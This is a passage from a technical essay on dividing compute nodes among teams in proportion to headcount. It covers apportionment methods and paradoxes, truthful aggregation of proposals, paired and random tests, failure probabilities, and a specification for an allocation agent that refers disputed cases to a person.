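Under Hamilton's method, the small team is one of the two that got a single node, and it can win the tie by inventing one person. If all five small teams do this, they are tied again, but four of them now get two nodes and the large team drops to 39. Under Webster's method, each team needs to invent eleven people to gain a node, because all six are exactly on a rounding threshold when the divisor is 10.67 and the next threshold is 10.67 people away.

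Any method that sometimes gives a team more nodes for reporting a larger headcount, and never fewer, rewards exaggeration, so changing the method doesn't remove the incentive. The company therefore needs headcounts from a source the teams can't edit, such as payroll records.

The company could instead ask people how they would divide the nodes, then combine their answers. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025) study when this can be done truthfully in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*. Each voter proposes a complete division, and the distance between a proposal and the result is the sum of the absolute differences in each recipient's number of nodes. A method is truthful if no voter can bring the result closer to the division they want by proposing a different one.

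Truthful methods exist if voters must propose whole units. For each recipient, these methods take the median of the voters' proposals and a set of artificial ones. The artificial proposals start at zero and rise one step at a time until the medians add up to the total. Medians discourage exaggeration because raising a proposal that is already above the median doesn't change the median.

Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that if voters may propose fractions, the only truthful methods that can return every division are dictatorial, in which one voter's proposal always decides the result. A designer who wants honest proposals should therefore ask for whole numbers of nodes, not fractions such as 1.6.

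The same paper also shows that one well-known method for divisible budgets stops being truthful when Hamilton's method rounds its output, although another stays truthful.

These results are about preferences, so they don't help to verify a headcount. Even if all 480 people vote, somebody still has to check that they exist. If each voter wants every node for their own team, the average proposal equals the exact shares, and one of the truthful methods guarantees each team that average rounded down or up. The large team gets 40 nodes, and the five small teams again have to divide eight.

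### Tests on pairs of inputs

*AgentAssay* describes metamorphic relations, which compare the answers to two related inputs. A tester can turn these relations into tests for this agent. The first step is to run the same input several times. If these answers differ, the tester can't tell whether a later difference comes from the change in the input or from the agent's inconsistency.

Six changes cover the failures in the earlier cases:

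| Change | Expected result | Methods that must fail on some input |
|---|---|---|
| Add one node | No team gets fewer nodes. | Hamilton |
| Raise one headcount | That team doesn't get fewer, and no other team gets more. | every method that satisfies the quota rule |
| Add a team that brings its own nodes | If the new team gets as many as it brought, no other team's number changes. | every method that satisfies the quota rule |
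| Split one team in two | The two parts together don't get more. | Hamilton and every divisor method except Jefferson |
| Reorder the names | Every team gets the same number as before. | any method that breaks ties by position in the list |
| Change one headcount by one | At most one node moves. | no divisor method, if there is more than one person per node |

The failures in the second row follow from Gölz and colleagues' proof for five claimants, because the changes it uses can be made one claim at a time. The failures in the third row follow from Balinski and Young's theorem that no coherent method satisfies the quota rule.

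Hamilton's method fails both tests in slight variations of the 48-node case. Suppose one small team has 21 people. It gets 2 nodes, the large team gets 40, and the other small teams get 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the first team hires a 22nd person, it still gets 2, but the large team drops to 39 and the other small teams get 2, 2, 2 and 1. The hire has moved a node from the large team to another small team, although neither team's headcount changed.

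The third test starts from the original six teams and adds a team of 26 people that brings two nodes. Under Hamilton's method, the new team gets two nodes, but the large team again drops to 39 and four of the five small teams now have two. Webster's method leaves the original teams' allocations unchanged in both tests.

One set of teams is not enough for the first test. Hamilton's method passes on the original six teams for every total number of nodes, as long as ties are always broken in the same order, but it fails on the teams of 145, 340 and 515 people from the Alabama case when the total rises from ten nodes to eleven.

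Splitting a team is the only change in the table that can make Webster's method fail. If the large team registers as about 66 accounts of six people each, it gets 43 nodes instead of 38, for the reasons given in the Montana case. The designer therefore has to control who can register a team.

The last test mainly measures how fragile a division is. Every fixed rule moves a node at some headcount, so the tester should record how many people each team could gain or lose before the division changes. Under Webster's method, each small team is one person away from losing half its nodes, while the large team would keep its 38 nodes at any headcount from 241 to 410.

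The same tests apply to systems that don't use a standard method. *Computable Fairness* (Park and Kim, 2026) proposes dividing resources such as GPU time among AI agents according to their contribution scores. An agent with score z gets a share proportional to e^(βz), so a larger β gives more to the agents with high scores. A controller adjusts β to keep the largest share near a target.

If three agents have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, their shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the top score then rises to 3 and the controller lowers β until the largest share is back at 66.5%, the other two shares become 21.4% and 12.1%. The middle agent has lost time to the bottom one, although neither agent's score changed. An operator might want this, since the controller is meant to limit concentration. But a tester who checked the formula only with β fixed would miss it.

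### Random inputs and exhaustive search

A program can generate thousands of random headcounts and run every test on each. Such simulations can also expose a mistake in a published theorem. *A Geometric View of Some Apportionment Paradoxes, Revisited* (McCune, 2026) describes a simulation of the Alabama paradox with three claimants and 10,000 seats. The paradox occurred in about 1 case in 36, while a formula published in 1992 predicted 1 in 12. McCune spent hours looking for a bug in the code before discovering that the formula was wrong.

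But random headcounts rarely include several equal teams, so tests that use only them would probably miss the problem in the 48-node case. A tester should add inputs by hand with equal teams, with one very large team among small ones, and with totals at which Webster's method has a tie.

Random tests can show that a method fails, but not that every possible method would. To show the latter, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. They found that when three voters divide three units among four alternatives, no method can be truthful, treat voters alike, and represent every group that agrees on an alternative and is large enough to deserve a unit. A group counts as represented if at least one member sees part of their proposal funded.

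The solver found that no method meets all three conditions. A human-readable version of the proof works through 45 sets of proposals and applies the truthfulness condition 203 times. A designer could run a similar check on a specification for a few teams and nodes before building the agent. If the conditions can't all hold in a small case, no agent can guarantee them in general.

### How often the failures occur

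Most published frequencies assume that every set of proportions is equally likely. For three claimants and a total of h, McCune proves that the probability of an Alabama paradox when one unit is added is

(h + 3)(h − 2) / (36h(h + 1)),

with a slightly different formula when h is one more than a multiple of three. This gives 2.8% for 48 nodes. At that rate, a tester needs about 107 random inputs for a 95% chance of catching Hamilton's method at least once.

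The risk depends heavily on the sizes of the claims. Janson and Linusson (2011), in *The Probability of the Alabama Paradox*, fix the proportions and let the total vary. With three claimants whose fractions of all claims are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃, the smallest loses a unit in a proportion

⅓(p₁ − p₃)(p₂ − p₃)

of all increases. For the teams of 145, 340 and 515 people, this is about 2.4%, or one added machine in 42. The maximum is just under one in 12, when two claimants are nearly equal and the third is tiny.

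The paradox is more common with many claimants. Janson and Linusson find that each added unit then causes an average of 0.123 claimants to lose a unit, so some team would lose a node about once for every eight nodes added to a cluster. Their formulas assume that the claims have no simple numerical relation to each other, so they don't cover teams with equal claims.

A team can also lose a node when several are added at once. In one of McCune's examples, two claimants each have 48.45% of the claims and a third has 3.1%. The third gets one unit out of 11 but none out of 20. Tests that add one node at a time over the whole range already cover such jumps, because the loss has to happen at one of those steps.

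For quota violations, Wunder and Cutrone (2025), in *Quantifying the Balinski-Young Theorem*, calculate exact probabilities with three claimants:

| Method | 10 units | 20 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hill | 4.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Dean | 5.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Adams | 11.1% | 9.4% | 8.2% |

Under each of the last three methods, the largest claimant gets one unit fewer than its exact share rounded down, while the other two get their exact shares rounded up.

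Webster's method no longer has a perfect record when every team is guaranteed a node, as the case of three claimants showed. In their later paper, Wunder and Cutrone find that as one of the three teams becomes negligibly small, the probability approaches about 19% for both Hill's and Dean's methods and zero for Jefferson's.

With more claimants, Webster's method can violate the quota rule even without a guaranteed minimum. Balinski and Young simulated 20,000 sets of populations for 50 states and 435 seats, excluding any set in which a state was due less than half a seat. Webster's method violated the quota rule in 37 of them, or about one in 540. This is three times the rate *Apportionment and rounding schemes* attributes to their experiments, but it is probably the better figure because Balinski and Young's own paper describes the set-up.

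That rate is a poor guide for a company with several equal teams, and the 48-node case isn't an isolated result. If the large team still has 400 people, the total is still 48 nodes, and the five small teams are all the same size, from 10 to 20 people, Webster's method violates the quota rule at six of the eleven possible sizes: 12, 13, 14, 16, 17 and 18. The company should estimate the frequency of violations from its own past headcounts and not rely on the published rates.

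### A specification for this agent

Varshney lists the options that the impossibility theorem leaves to a designer. This specification keeps monotonicity and accepts some violations of the quota rule. The conditions are in order of priority:

1. Allocate whole nodes, and never more than the cluster has.
2. Give teams with equal headcounts equal numbers of nodes, except where a tie makes this impossible.
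3. Never take a node from a team because the total grew, because its own headcount grew while the others stayed the same, or because a new team joined with its own nodes.
4. Favour neither large teams nor small ones over the long run.
5. Keep every team less than one node from its exact share where the first four conditions allow it. This is the condition given up: the agent reports violations but doesn't correct them.

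Webster's method satisfies the first four conditions together. The ranking is there so that anyone who later wants to add a rule or replace the method knows which condition matters more.

The remaining instructions settle the choices that "in proportion to headcount" left open:

- Run a fixed program for Webster's method. Do not work out the division by other means. As a check, confirm that no transfer of a node would reduce the sum of a²/p over all teams, where a is a team's number of nodes and p is its headcount. (Buchanan and Zhen (2026), in *Congressional Apportionment*, introduce the classical methods through such links to optimisation.)
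- Count the nodes that pass the health check at 6 p.m.
- Take headcounts from the payroll on the first of the month. Treat all accounts that charge the same budget as one team.
- Give a tied node to the smaller team. Between equal teams, follow a published order that the company draws by lot each January.
- Add or remove nodes only by changing the total and dividing again. A separate step afterwards could undo the guarantees, as it did in Germany.
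- Before publishing a division, run the paired tests on tonight's figures, except the one for splitting a team, and compare the result with last night's.

A person decides in these cases:

- A team is a whole node or more from its exact share. The decision stands until the total or a headcount changes.
- A paired test fails. Until the person decides, last night's division stays in force, apart from any nodes that have failed.
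- A team disputes its headcount and the correction would move a node.
- Teams merge or split.
- Somebody asks to change the method or the order of the conditions.

The person sees last night's division beside tonight's, with the exact shares and the smallest change in each headcount that would move a node.

On the first night, the agent would refer the division to a person, because the large team gets 38 nodes although its exact share is 40. Buying a few more nodes wouldn't solve this. The large team would get all of them at first, but its exact share would also grow, so the gap wouldn't fall below one node until the cluster had 55 nodes. If the teams can share nodes, the person should probably divide GPUs instead. Otherwise, the person would choose between accepting 38 and rotating the spare nodes, depending on how long the small teams' jobs run.
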